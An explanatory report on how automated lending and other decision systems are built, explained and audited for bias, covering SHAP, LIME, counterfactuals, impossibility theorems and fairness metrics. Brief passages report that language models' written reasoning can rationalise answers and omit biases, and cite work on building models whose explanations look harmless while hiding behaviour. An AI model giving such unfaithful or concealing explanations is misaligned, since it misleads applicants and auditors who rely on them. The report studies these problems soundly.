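# Explanation Failure and Bias Amplification in Automated Decision Systems: Causes and Detection

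## How automated decisions are made, explained and checked for bias

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends a decision about a person, such as whether a bank lends to them, an employer interviews them, or a benefits office checks them for fraud. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), a page from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, lists landlords, employers, courts, public agencies and insurance companies among the users of such systems. In most of these systems, a statistical model fitted to past cases turns a person's details into a score, and a rule turns the score into a decision.

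Automated decision systems can fail in two ways that accuracy does not measure. The explanation for a decision may not describe how the system reached it, or may not help the person who receives it. The system may also widen differences between groups that were already in its data. These problems have mostly separate causes, but they are connected in practice because a person who suspects unequal treatment often has little evidence besides the explanation.

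### One loan application, from target to retraining

Suppose a woman who earns £30,000 a year and has a clean record on earlier debts applies to an online lender for a loan. The lender settled much of what will happen to her application before she submitted it.

Developers of an automated decision system first choose a target, which is the outcome the model will predict. Lenders want creditworthy customers, but creditworthiness is not directly recorded in their data, so developers need a stand-in. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the probability that a borrower misses a payment. Small changes in the target can change who benefits. The paper cites research on tax audits in which a model that predicted the amount of misreported tax selected markedly different people from a model that predicted whether the amount passed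 a set limit. The target also limits every later explanation. In the lending example, an explanation can only account for the prediction of a missed payment, which is narrower than a judgment of creditworthiness.

The developers then need records of past borrowers, including the details they gave (the inputs) and whether they repaid (the label). Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, separate several problems often lumped together as "biased data". Past discrimination can leave one group poorer, so that even perfectly accurate records pass that difference on to the model. A group may have too few records for the model to be reliable on its members. Or the recorded quantity may be a poor measure of the one that matters, and worse for some groups than for others. These problems need different remedies, which the paper illustrates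 with two imaginary engineers. One builds a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's, and she improves it by adding photographs of women. The other builds a model that ranks job candidates from ratings by human assessors. Adding more women to his data doesn't help, because the problem is in the ratings.

Cleaning the data can also introduce bias. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026) applied a standard filter for "noisy" labels to consumer credit records, and the filter removed labels of default at significantly different rates across income brackets. Deleting the column for race or sex does not usually help. Race and sex are *protected attributes*, characteristics on which the law restricts unequal treatment, and earlier lending studies reviewed in the same paper found that flexible models readily reconstruct them from correlated inputs. An input that carries such information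 without naming it is a *proxy*. A postcode may be a proxy for ethnicity, in which case an explanation that cites the postcode is accurate but does not tell the applicant what it stood for.

Training fits a model to the records. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) represents the model as a function $f$ that turns an applicant's inputs $X$ into a prediction $\hat{Y} = f(X)$ of an outcome $Y$ that nobody knows yet. Developers typically tune $f$ for accuracy over all borrowers together, so a pattern that holds in a large group can override a different pattern in a small one. They also often choose model types that no one can read directly, such as ensembles of hundreds of decision trees, so explanation becomes a separate task.

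Suppose the applicant's score is 0.64, an estimated 64% chance of repaying. The lender still needs a threshold for approval. If a default costs the lender twice what a repaid loan earns, lending is profitable on average only when $p > 2(1-p)$, which means the chance of repayment $p$ must exceed two thirds. The applicant falls just short. If two groups' scores are distributed differently, moving the threshold a few points can widen or narrow the gap between their approval rates without any change to the model. The applicant also can't learn how close she was to the threshold from an explanation of the score alone.

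A loan officer may review the file before the lender sends a refusal. Suresh and Guttag warn that people act on predictions in ways the developers did not model, such as when a judge interprets a risk score unexpectedly. An officer who overrides refusals more readily for one group creates a gap that testing the model alone will not reveal. If the officer decides for other reasons, an explanation of the model's score does not explain the decision.

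Once the lender refuses her, it will not learn whether she would have repaid. Outcomes that are seen only for the people the system accepted or investigated are called *selective labels*. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, gives the example of LendingClub, a US lending platform that rejected 337,277 of its 390,644 applications in 2012, or 86%. Nobody observed how those people would have repaid. Collecting more records of the same kind does not solve the problem. Mansouri describes a population in which outcomes are visible for only a quarter of the people and split evenly between the two possible results. Depending on the hidden three quarters, the true share of either result could be anywhere between 12.5% and 87.5%, and either of two rival predictors could be the riskier one.

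Later the lender retrains its model, and the new repayment records come only from people the old model approved. This can start a *feedback loop*, a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it is later trained on. Baumann describes the loop in credit, where scores affect who receives loans, loans produce repayment histories, and those histories affect later scores. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) simulates a simple version with credit scores from 1 to 10, where approval changes a person's later score and refusal leaves it unchanged. Retraining also affects explanations, because advice on how to qualify next time holds only while the model it came from is in use.

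### Forms of explanation

Most methods for explaining a decision are separate from the model that made it. They produce a *post-hoc explanation*, an account generated after the decision without changing the model. Different methods explain the same refusal quite differently.

A *feature attribution* gives each input a score for its share in the output. SHAP, a widely used method of this kind, comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the inputs are the players, and the payoff is the distance between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant. Input $i$ receives the score

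$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where $F$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any subset that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the inputs in $S$ hold the applicant's own values and the others vary. The bracket is the change in that average when input $i$ joins the known ones. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. In words, SHAP averages the effect of revealing an input over every order in which one could reveal them all.

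Suppose the lender's model has only two inputs, income and repayment record, and an average prediction of 0.50. Fixing the woman's income at £30,000 lowers the average to 0.40. Fixing only her clean record raises it to 0.70, and fixing both gives her actual score, 0.64. Income therefore contributes −0.10 when it is fixed first and −0.06 when it is fixed after the record, so its SHAP value is the mean, −0.08. The record contributes +0.20 when it is fixed first and +0.24 when it is fixed second, so its SHAP value is +0.22. The two values add up to 0.14, the difference between her score and the average.

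Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up in this way, only one set of scores meets three conditions: the scores sum to the prediction, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. The proof does not specify how the unknown inputs should vary. Lundberg and Lee average over people who share the applicant's known values. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes another version as widely used, in which the unknown inputs vary as they do in the whole population. When inputs are correlated, the two versions can give the same applicant different scores.

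A *local surrogate model* is a simple model that imitates a complex one near a single case. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known example, LIME. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, gets the complex model's prediction for each, gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, and fits a short linear formula to the results. Formally, it chooses the simple model $g$ that minimises $L(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ measures how badly $g$ imitates the complex model $f$ near the case $x$, $\pi_x$ sets what counts as near, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. In the paper's example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME shows sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

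LIME can expose a model that makes correct predictions for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts on Christianity from posts on atheism with 94% accuracy. The explanation showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly all of them in the atheism class. LIME aims only at *local fidelity*, so an input that matters near one case may not matter elsewhere. If the model is strongly nonlinear even near the case, no short linear formula will describe it well.

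A *counterfactual explanation* names a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give an example that fits this applicant: the lender refused her on an income of £30,000 but would have lent to her on £45,000. Their ideal counterfactual changes the inputs as little as possible, but they concede that the smallest change is not always the most helpful, since some inputs are beyond a person's control. They also concede that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than one, and they make no claim about causes in the world. A new job that pays £45,000 would change other details of the application, so the lender might still refuse her.

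A decision can also be explained with a rule. An *anchor*, as Günther and colleagues define it, is a set of conditions that the applicant meets, together with the share of people meeting them who get the same decision from the model. An anchor for the refusal might be an income under £32,000, with the model refusing 96% of such applicants. The share measures how dependable the rule is, but a very dependable rule may cover almost nobody besides the applicant.

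Language models can produce *written reasoning*, also called chain of thought, which is text that comes before or with the answer. For this application, a model might write that the income is modest for the sum requested, that the clean record does not make up for it, and that the lender should refuse. No separate method derives this text from the model's computations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that researchers introduced the technique mainly to improve performance on multi-step tasks, and that a coherent chain may rationalise an answer without reflecting what produced it. In loan-approval tests, *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) found biases that the models' written reasoning did not mention.

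### Plausible, faithful and usable

An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, *faithful* if it correctly describes what the model's output depends on, and *usable* if it lets its recipient predict, correct, contest or change a decision. Sun draws much the same distinction but calls the last property "utility".

Whether an explanation is correct or only convincing matters in practice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) consider a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached it. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case of all. Reading the explanation more carefully would not protect the judge, because anyone who could tell by inspection whether it was faithful would already understand the model and not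 need the explanation. Language models make the problem worse because they write fluently whatever the basis of their answers. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) describes their self-explanations as plausible by default and suggests that training on human feedback may work against faithfulness.

An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. Better user performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Tests of faithfulness have to work on the model itself, for example by removing the inputs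 that an explanation marks as important and checking whether the output changes.

A faithful explanation can still be useless. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow an explanation with hundreds or thousands of contributing inputs, even if every weight is shown. Usefulness also depends on what the recipient wants. Wachter and colleagues list three aims for the recipient: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change. If the lender told the applicant that it would have approved her if she had been ten years younger, she could change nothing, but she would have good grounds to contest the decision because age is a protected attribute. Her SHAP values show that income counted against her, but not how much more she would need to earn. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes work that matches explanation methods to clients, loan officers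 and regulators, and notes that credit-scoring research has barely examined whether rejected applicants have a fair chance of approval later.

Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simpler than the model loses something, and they prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a particular model, task or kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful outright.

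### Measuring a difference between groups

Finding out whether a lender refuses one group more often than another requires counting decisions across many applicants, which an explanation of one refusal cannot replace. The table shows the same model's decisions for two imaginary groups of 200 applicants each. It assumes that we know who would repay, which no real lender does. An applicant "defaults" here if they would not repay.

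| Quantity | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | | 200 | 200 |
| Would repay | | 120 | 80 |
| Approved | | 110 | 70 |
| Approved and would repay | | 100 | 56 |
| Base rate | would repay ÷ applicants | 60% | 40% |
| Selection rate | approved ÷ applicants | 55% | 35% |
| Impact ratio | selection rate ÷ highest selection rate | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| True positive rate | approved repayers ÷ all repayers | 83.3% | 70.0% |
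| False positive rate | approved defaulters ÷ all defaulters | 12.5% | 11.7% |
| Precision | approved repayers ÷ all approved | 90.9% | 80.0% |

The *selection rate* can be calculated from the decisions alone, so it is a natural place to start. When the US lender Upstart, the civil rights organisation NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax agreed in 2020 to examine Upstart's lending model, the investigators first checked whether selection rates for Black and white applicants differed by a legally relevant amount. Black and colleagues report that the rates did, and that the investigators then searched for a model that would perform as well with a smaller gap. The *impact ratio* expresses such a gap as one group's selection rate divided by another's. For group B relative to group A, it is 0.64.

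Error rates compare the lender's decisions with who would have repaid. The lender turns away 20 of the 120 people in group A who would have repaid (17%) and 24 of the 80 in group B (30%), so a reliable applicant is more likely to be refused in group B. One credit study reviewed in *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) considers error rates particularly relevant to lending because wrongly refusing someone and wrongly approving someone cost different amounts. *Precision* measures the share of approved applicants who repay. Among those approved, 9% default in group A and 20% in group B, so by this measure the lender has been more lenient with group B.

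So the same decisions look harsh or lenient towards group B depending on the measure. Baumann sets out the corresponding fairness criteria: equal selection rates (demographic parity), equal true and false positive rates (equalised odds), or equal predictive values, including precision (sufficiency). When base rates differ between groups, an imperfect model generally cannot meet all three, and choosing among them means judging which inequality matters.

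Each of these gaps is a *disparity*, a difference between groups in decisions or in errors. *Bias amplification* is the narrower case in which the disparity in a model's outputs is larger than the one in the data or other baseline it is compared with. In the table, the groups differ by 20 points both in the share of people who would repay (60% against 40%) and in the share approved (55% against 35%), so the model's decisions show a disparity but do not amplify it. If the lender had approved 120 people from group A and 60 from group B, the approval gap would have been 30 points, an amplification of 10 points.

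Whether this counts as amplification depends on the scale and the baseline. The ratio between the two groups is 0.67 for base rates and 0.64 for selection rates, so the disparity widens slightly when measured as a ratio. Researchers have devised formal metrics that make these choices in different ways. Selective labels make the baseline harder to measure, because a real lender sees repayment only among the people it approved. Among them, the groups' repayment rates differ by 11 points (91% against 80%). Anyone who used that figure as the baseline would conclude that a 20-point gap in approvals was amplification, although the repayment gap among all applicants was also 20 points. The lender can compute its selection rates and precision from its own files, but not its true and false positive rates, which also require repayment outcomes for the applicants it rejected.

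A finding of no amplification also does not show that the model is fair. Group B's lower base rate may itself come from past discrimination, and 24 of its members who would have repaid did not get a loan. Calling the model "biased" does not settle whether it is unfair, because "bias" can also mean any systematic shift, regardless of who gains or loses. Suresh and Guttag use "selection bias" in this sense when the training data follow a different distribution from the population, which can happen without harm to any group.

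### Kinds of evidence

Mathematical proofs can establish what no explanation method or model could achieve under stated assumptions, but not how often those assumptions hold. In experiments on models, researchers can test an explanation against an answer they planted, and compare the gap between groups before and after training. Experiments with people can test whether an explanation helps anyone predict, correct or contest a decision. Audits of deployed systems, which are structured tests against a stated standard, measure how real decisions affected applicants, as far as the operator's records allow. Court files and official inquiries can show what an organisation knew about its system, what reasons it gave the people affected, and what it did once the errors came to light.

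## What mathematics proves about the limits of explanations

Suppose a lender's model uses a single input, scaled so that applicants are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and one applicant's input is 0.8. Consider two possible models. The first returns the input unchanged, $f(x) = x$. The second returns 0.3 for inputs below 0.6 and $1.6 - x$ for the rest. Both predict 0.8 for this applicant, and both average 0.5 over all applicants (in the second model, inputs below 0.6 contribute 0.18 and the rest contribute 0.32). With only one input, the SHAP score is the applicant's prediction minus that average, so it is 0.3 under either model.

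The applicant wants to know whether raising the input would help. At 0.9, the first model outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.7. If the lender approves scores above two thirds, an applicant who moved up to 0.95 would keep the loan under the first model but lose it under the second, where the score would fall to 0.65. The SHAP score measures exactly how far each prediction lies above the average, but a prediction can be above average whether raising the input would help or hurt.

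### No better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the problem goes well beyond this example. Their main theorem covers every feature attribution method with two properties. The first is *completeness*, which SHAP showed in the loan example. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction for an input and its average prediction over a baseline, which for SHAP is usually the training data.

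$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

The second property is *linearity*. If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input receives the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slope along a straight path from a baseline case to the applicant.

Completeness makes an applicant's score depend on the model's outputs for people with very different inputs. If the second model stays the same from 0.6 upward but outputs a constant $c$ instead of 0.3 below that point, its average output becomes $0.6c + 0.32$ and the applicant's SHAP score becomes $0.48 - 0.6c$. The score is 0.48 when $c = 0$, zero when $c = 0.8$, and −0.12 when $c = 1$. In all these models, the output near 0.8 falls one for one as the input rises. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that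 for any behaviour near the applicant and any score, some model has both. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a zero score does not imply that the input has no effect.

They state the consequence as a hypothesis test. A user has two hypotheses about the model near the applicant, such as "raising the input helps" and "raising it hurts", and must choose between them from the attribution alone. *Specificity* is the probability that the user accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and *sensitivity* is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the hypothesis. The theorem says that

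$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A user who ignores the explanation and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which is already at the limit. The scores are "no better than random guessing" in the sense that no rule for reading them can guarantee a better trade-off.

The theorem requires a class of models rich enough to bend as the second model does, which includes ordinary neural networks but not linear models. For a linear model, the scores are enough to recover each input's effect. The theorem also concerns guarantees, and a lender's actual model could behave much better than the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues looked at average performance too. In a simple family of curves, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random, the sign of the score disagreed with the direction of the slope in 25% to 50% of cases. They then trained neural networks on three image datasets and five tabular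 datasets, one of them on credit approval. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. LIME and the plain slope of the model did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

They advise defining the question precisely and then querying the model directly. In the opening example, running the model once at 0.9 answers the question. They also prove that random queries can test whether an output responds to certain inputs at all, if the output has a known maximum steepness. With ten inputs, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect whether a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested. *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026), a post on the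 Bank of England's staff blog, also recommends "what if" tests of this kind, after a simulation in which mildly correlated inputs upset the importance rankings of four popular methods. Such tests suit a lender or a regulator better than an applicant, who usually can't run the model.

### What an explanation rules out

Bilodeau and colleagues deal only with feature attributions. Günther and colleagues developed a framework that also covers anchors and counterfactuals. It represents what the recipient of an explanation already knows as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be. Once the recipient learns the prediction for applicant $x_0$, they can discard every function that would have given a different one, which leaves the set $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$. The explanation then lets them discard every remaining function inconsistent with it, which leaves $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$.

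Discarding a few functions is not enough to make an explanation useful. A decision tree's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere. Learning that the slope is zero at $x_0$ rules out trees with a step exactly there, but reveals nothing about anyone else's prediction. Günther and colleagues therefore compare the two sets on a random sample $S$ of other people. An explanation is *informative* if, for some samples, it rules out a pattern of predictions that was possible before:

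$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

Here $|_S$ means that only the predictions on the sample count. If every pattern remains possible with probability 1, the explanation is uninformative. The table gives their main results. A gradient explanation gives the model's slope with respect to each input at the applicant's position. The SHAP results are for the version in which unknown inputs vary as they do in the whole population.

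| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even one with limited slope; any polynomial | the slope is limited and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth, or a sum of such trees with one for each input | the model is a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with exceptions | a tree of any depth | the model is a tree of limited depth |
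| Anchor without exceptions | none of these classes | the model is a tree, whatever its depth |
| Counterfactual, perhaps not the nearest | a tree of any depth; any continuous or differentiable function | the model is a tree of limited depth, or has limited slope and the lender also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Counterfactual, certainly the nearest | none of these classes | the model is a tree of any depth, or any continuous or differentiable function |

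The negative results all rely on the fact that a complex model's output can change abruptly. A curve can follow a straight line almost perfectly and still have tiny ripples, so its slope at one point could be anything. For SHAP, the applicant's scores depend on the model's overall average and on its outputs for people who share at least one exact value with the applicant. A deep tree can put any finite list of other people into boxes small enough to exclude the applicant's values, then change their predictions without changing the applicant's scores.

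The same reasoning applies to the anchor in the earlier loan example, under which the model refuses 96% of applicants with incomes below £32,000. Any particular person could be among the other 4%. Only an anchor with no exceptions fixes the decision for everyone who meets the rule. The lender's search for the £45,000 counterfactual may have found an isolated point of approval, with refusal again at £45,100. If the lender could guarantee that no smaller change would have worked, the applicant would learn that everything closer to her application leads to refusal. Günther and colleagues note that practical implementations rely on search heuristics and offer no such guarantee.

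A shallow tree lacks this freedom. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight leaves, so it can produce at most eight different scores. One leaf determines the applicant's score, so at most seven remain for fitting other people's scores. A counterfactual uses another leaf, so at most six remain, and the tree can no longer produce some patterns of scores that were possible before.

This definition is strict because it counts only what the recipient can rule out for certain. A 96% anchor still makes refusal likely for a randomly chosen person who meets the rule, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic reasoning to future work. The definition is also lenient, because any restriction counts as information, however slight. Günther and colleagues' proof for SHAP on trees of depth $K$ uses samples of about $2^K$ people, which is over a billion at depth 30. They describe informativeness as necessary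 for a useful explanation but not sufficient.

The negative results hold even when the lender is honest and the calculations are exact. Collecting more explanations does not help, because any finite number of them leaves the same patterns possible, provided, in the case of anchors, that the rules don't overlap. Information about the model itself does help. If a lender named £45,000 and also guaranteed approval for every income within £2,000 of it, with the other inputs unchanged, the applicant could rely on that guarantee.

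### Inputs that are unrelated to the outcome

An attribution can describe a model correctly and still mislead people about the world, because models sometimes use inputs that have no connection with the outcome. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The model must recover a signal $z$, which is either +1 or −1. The first input is the signal plus some noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$. The second is only the noise, $x_2 = \eta$, so it cannot predict $z$ on its own. Yet the best model is $x_1 - x_2$, which cancels the noise and recovers $z$ perfectly. Inputs like $x_2$ are called *suppressor variables*.

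For a person with $z = 1$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the inputs are 1.5 and 0.5, and the model's output is 1. If the noise averages zero, the population version of SHAP gives the first input +1.5 and the second −0.5. The second input carries no information about $z$, but a reader would naturally conclude from the −0.5 that high values of it are a bad sign. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the other version of SHAP, which averages over people who share the known values, gives the second input a value of the opposite sign, about +0.05.

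Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, list LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactual explanations among the other methods that give weight to suppressors. They think suppressors are common in real data. For example, blood pressure may predict a disease that is unrelated to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model will use age to correct the reading.

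Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the explanation is for. The model's output does depend on $x_2$, so a non-zero score is faithful in the sense used here. Removing $x_2$ would also make the predictions worse, so the score would pass the usual test of faithfulness. The mistake is to infer that $x_2$ predicts the outcome. Haufe and colleagues argue that people need this inference for most of the things they want to do with explanations, including checking a model against expert knowledge and choosing what to change in the real world.

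Suppressors also make discrimination harder to detect. If a hiring test overstates one group's ability by a fixed amount, a model that has each candidate's group as an input can subtract the error, and group membership will then receive a non-zero score. Haufe and colleagues point out that a weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may mean either that the model exploits the attribute or that it removes the attribute's influence from another input, and the score alone does not show which.

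### Inputs that cannot change the decision

Another criticism concerns logically irrelevant inputs. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. When the first input is 1, the output is 1. When the first input is 0, the output is 1.5 if the second input is 1 and −0.5 if it is 0. For a person whose inputs are both 1, only the first input matters, because the output cannot change as long as that input stays at 1.

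SHAP assigns the importance the other way round. The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. Fixing the first input raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. But if the second input is already fixed, the average is 1.25, and fixing the first lowers it by 0.25. The two effects cancel, so the decisive first input scores 0. The second input contributes 0.5 when it is fixed first and nothing when it is fixed second, so it scores 0.25. Létoffé and colleagues also describe models with smoothly varying outputs for which SHAP scores have the same defect.

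*Explainability is Not a Game* gives a more concrete case, in which a college predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. The model predicts one activity for every honours student, whatever their other details. Yet for an honours student from a city who studies science, honours status scores 0, while the urban home scores 0.08 and the choice of science −0.5. If the college changes its predictions only for arts students outside the honours programme, from 4 and 7 activities to 2 and 3, the score for honours status rises to 0.28 and it ranks as the most important input, even though the honours student's details and prediction are the same as before.

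The article also reports results for every non-constant function of four yes-or-no inputs. More than 99% of them showed at least one of the problems it lists, though none showed the complete reversal found in the student example. Lenders would never use most of these functions, so the figure does not estimate how often SHAP misleads in practice.

The critics want to know which inputs guarantee the prediction. Defenders of SHAP can reply that it instead measures how much learning an input's value shifts the average prediction across the population. It does so correctly in these examples. *Null importance* (2026) points out that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the value function, the $v(S)$ in the SHAP formula.

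Létoffé and colleagues propose a different value function, which is 1 if the known inputs guarantee the prediction and 0 if they don't. With this function, the first input in their two-input example scores 1 and the second scores 0. No fast exact algorithm is known for this method, and for complex models their tool checks the guarantee only on a sample of cases. They compared its rankings with SHAP's on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical), and the average ranged from 0 on images of handwritten digits to 0.84 on a small dataset of flowers. These figures measure how much the two definitions differ, but not which of them would serve a refused applicant better.

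### Why a zero score for race proves little

Someone who checks for racial discrimination by looking at the score for race can miss a large disparity. Suppose the lender's model receives both race and postcode, but approves everyone from one postcode and nobody else. If 80% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B live there, those are also the groups' selection rates, and the impact ratio is 0.5. Yet the population version of SHAP gives race a score of exactly zero for every applicant, because changing race while keeping the postcode never changes the decision. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states the general rule that this version gives zero to any input the model doesn't use.

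The version that averages over people with the same known values gives a different result. If the groups are equally large, the overall approval rate is 60%. Learning only that an applicant is in group B lowers the expected rate to 40%, a change of −0.2. If the postcode is already known, learning race changes nothing. Race therefore scores −0.1 for every member of group B and +0.1 for every member of group A.

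So this version does pick up the connection between race and postcode, but it would do the same for any other unused input correlated with the postcode, such as the applicant's choice of supermarket. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) finds the same weakness in a Shapley measure of overall importance, which gives an input zero only if it is independent of both the outcome and all the other inputs. The two versions of SHAP agree only when the inputs are mutually independent (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026), so a score for race means little unless the lender says which version it used.

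A model can use race even when race scores zero. If race were the first input in the two-input example above, it would score zero even though it was the only input that could change the applicant's output. An investigator can check whether the model uses race by changing race in the application and running the model again, but in the postcode example this would reveal nothing about the gap between the groups.

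### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Even a perfect explanation describes only the model the lender happened to choose. Suppose one model refuses everyone who has been in their job for a short time, and another refuses everyone with a high credit card balance. On 1,000 past borrowers, each model is correct for 900, and each is wrong about different people. Accuracy gives the lender no reason to prefer either model, but they disagree about 200 borrowers. If both models refuse a borrower, the reason would be a short time in the job under one and a high balance under the other, and both explanations would be faithful.

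Researchers call this *model multiplicity*. It means that a faithful reason need not be the only one the data would support. If members of one group change jobs more often, the choice between the two models also affects how many of them get loans. The investigators of Upstart's lending model relied on this freedom to choose between models when they searched for an alternative. A lender could also use it to hide something. Günther and colleagues cite research on building models whose explanations always look harmless, by exploiting disagreement between explanation methods.

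### Checking explanations from outside

Applicants who don't trust a lender might try to check its explanations themselves. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) consider an auditor, or a group of applicants who pool their letters, with access only to the decisions and explanations for a random sample of people. They treat each explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. The auditor must estimate how many applicants received a rule that fails too often in its region.

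To test a rule, the auditor needs other people in the region. An anchor that covers 5% of applicants is easy to test, since a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 people it covers. If a region contains one applicant in a million, the auditor needs about a million cases to expect even one from that region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the required number of cases grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the share of the population in the smallest region. With too few cases, any auditing method will be wrong at least a third of the time for some combination of model and explanations. They also give a method that succeeds when the regions are reasonably large.

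Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg constructed an example to show that the regions can be extremely small. The data lie on three spheres, one inside another, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere must either be wrong for at least a sixth of its region or use a region that contains at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, that is less than one person in a billion. However, they expect anchors on tables with few inputs to remain auditable. Their results do not cover SHAP, which does not define a region. Even a rule that passes an audit can match the model locally and still mislead people in other ways.

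Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that applicants and campaign groups can't verify explanations in complex settings, and that auditors will need more access to the model. The type of access matters because the proof assumes an auditor who can't choose which cases to examine. An auditor who could submit invented applications close to a real one would not have to wait for similar applicants to appear, and could run the direct tests that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg leave open exactly how much access would be enough.

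### Models that people can read directly

One response to these results is to stop using post-hoc explanations. As Günther and colleagues recount, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin called for this in 2019, arguing that they can be "misleading and often wrong". For high-stakes decisions, she proposed using models simple enough to read, such as a short table of points or a shallow decision tree. Such a model doesn't need a separate explanation that could misdescribe it. An applicant shown the second formula in the opening example would see that the score falls as the input rises beyond 0.6.

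Günther and colleagues give this position some support. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for everyone only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of this for tabular data. But people could often read a simple model directly instead. The group's result on sums of trees shows how much more they could learn by doing so. In such a model, each input contributes separately, and SHAP recovers the applicant's contributions exactly. If the trees can be arbitrarily deep, those contributions still reveal nothing about how the model treats other values of the same inputs, which someone could see from the whole curve for each input.

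But a readable model does not solve every problem in this section. Haufe and colleagues point out that the best model in the suppressor example is a simple subtraction of two inputs, yet people still misread its weights unless they know how the inputs are related. They accept that a model with few inputs leaves less to investigate. The postcode rule is even easier to read than a points table, yet it approves group B at half the rate of group A. Two readable models can also be equally accurate but refuse different people.

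Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect strong resistance to any requirement that companies publish models they regard as valuable intellectual property. If the lender keeps its points table secret, the refused applicant still depends on the reasons in the lender's letter.

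## Mathematical models of how bias grows in training and after deployment

A readable model with accurate explanations can still widen the gap between two groups. Suppose 60% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B would repay a loan, and the lender knows only each applicant's group. Its best estimate of the chance of repayment is 0.6 for anyone in group A and 0.4 for anyone in group B. If it approves everyone with an estimate of at least 0.5, it approves all of group A and none of group B, which turns a 20-point gap in repayment into a 100-point gap in approvals.

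### Turning scores into decisions

The scores in this example are *calibrated*, which means that 60% of the people with a score of 0.6 repay, and likewise for every other score. When scores are calibrated within each group, a group's average score equals its base rate, so the average scores also differ by 20 points and do not amplify the gap. The threshold adds the other 80 points by rounding every 0.6 up to 1 and every 0.4 down to 0.

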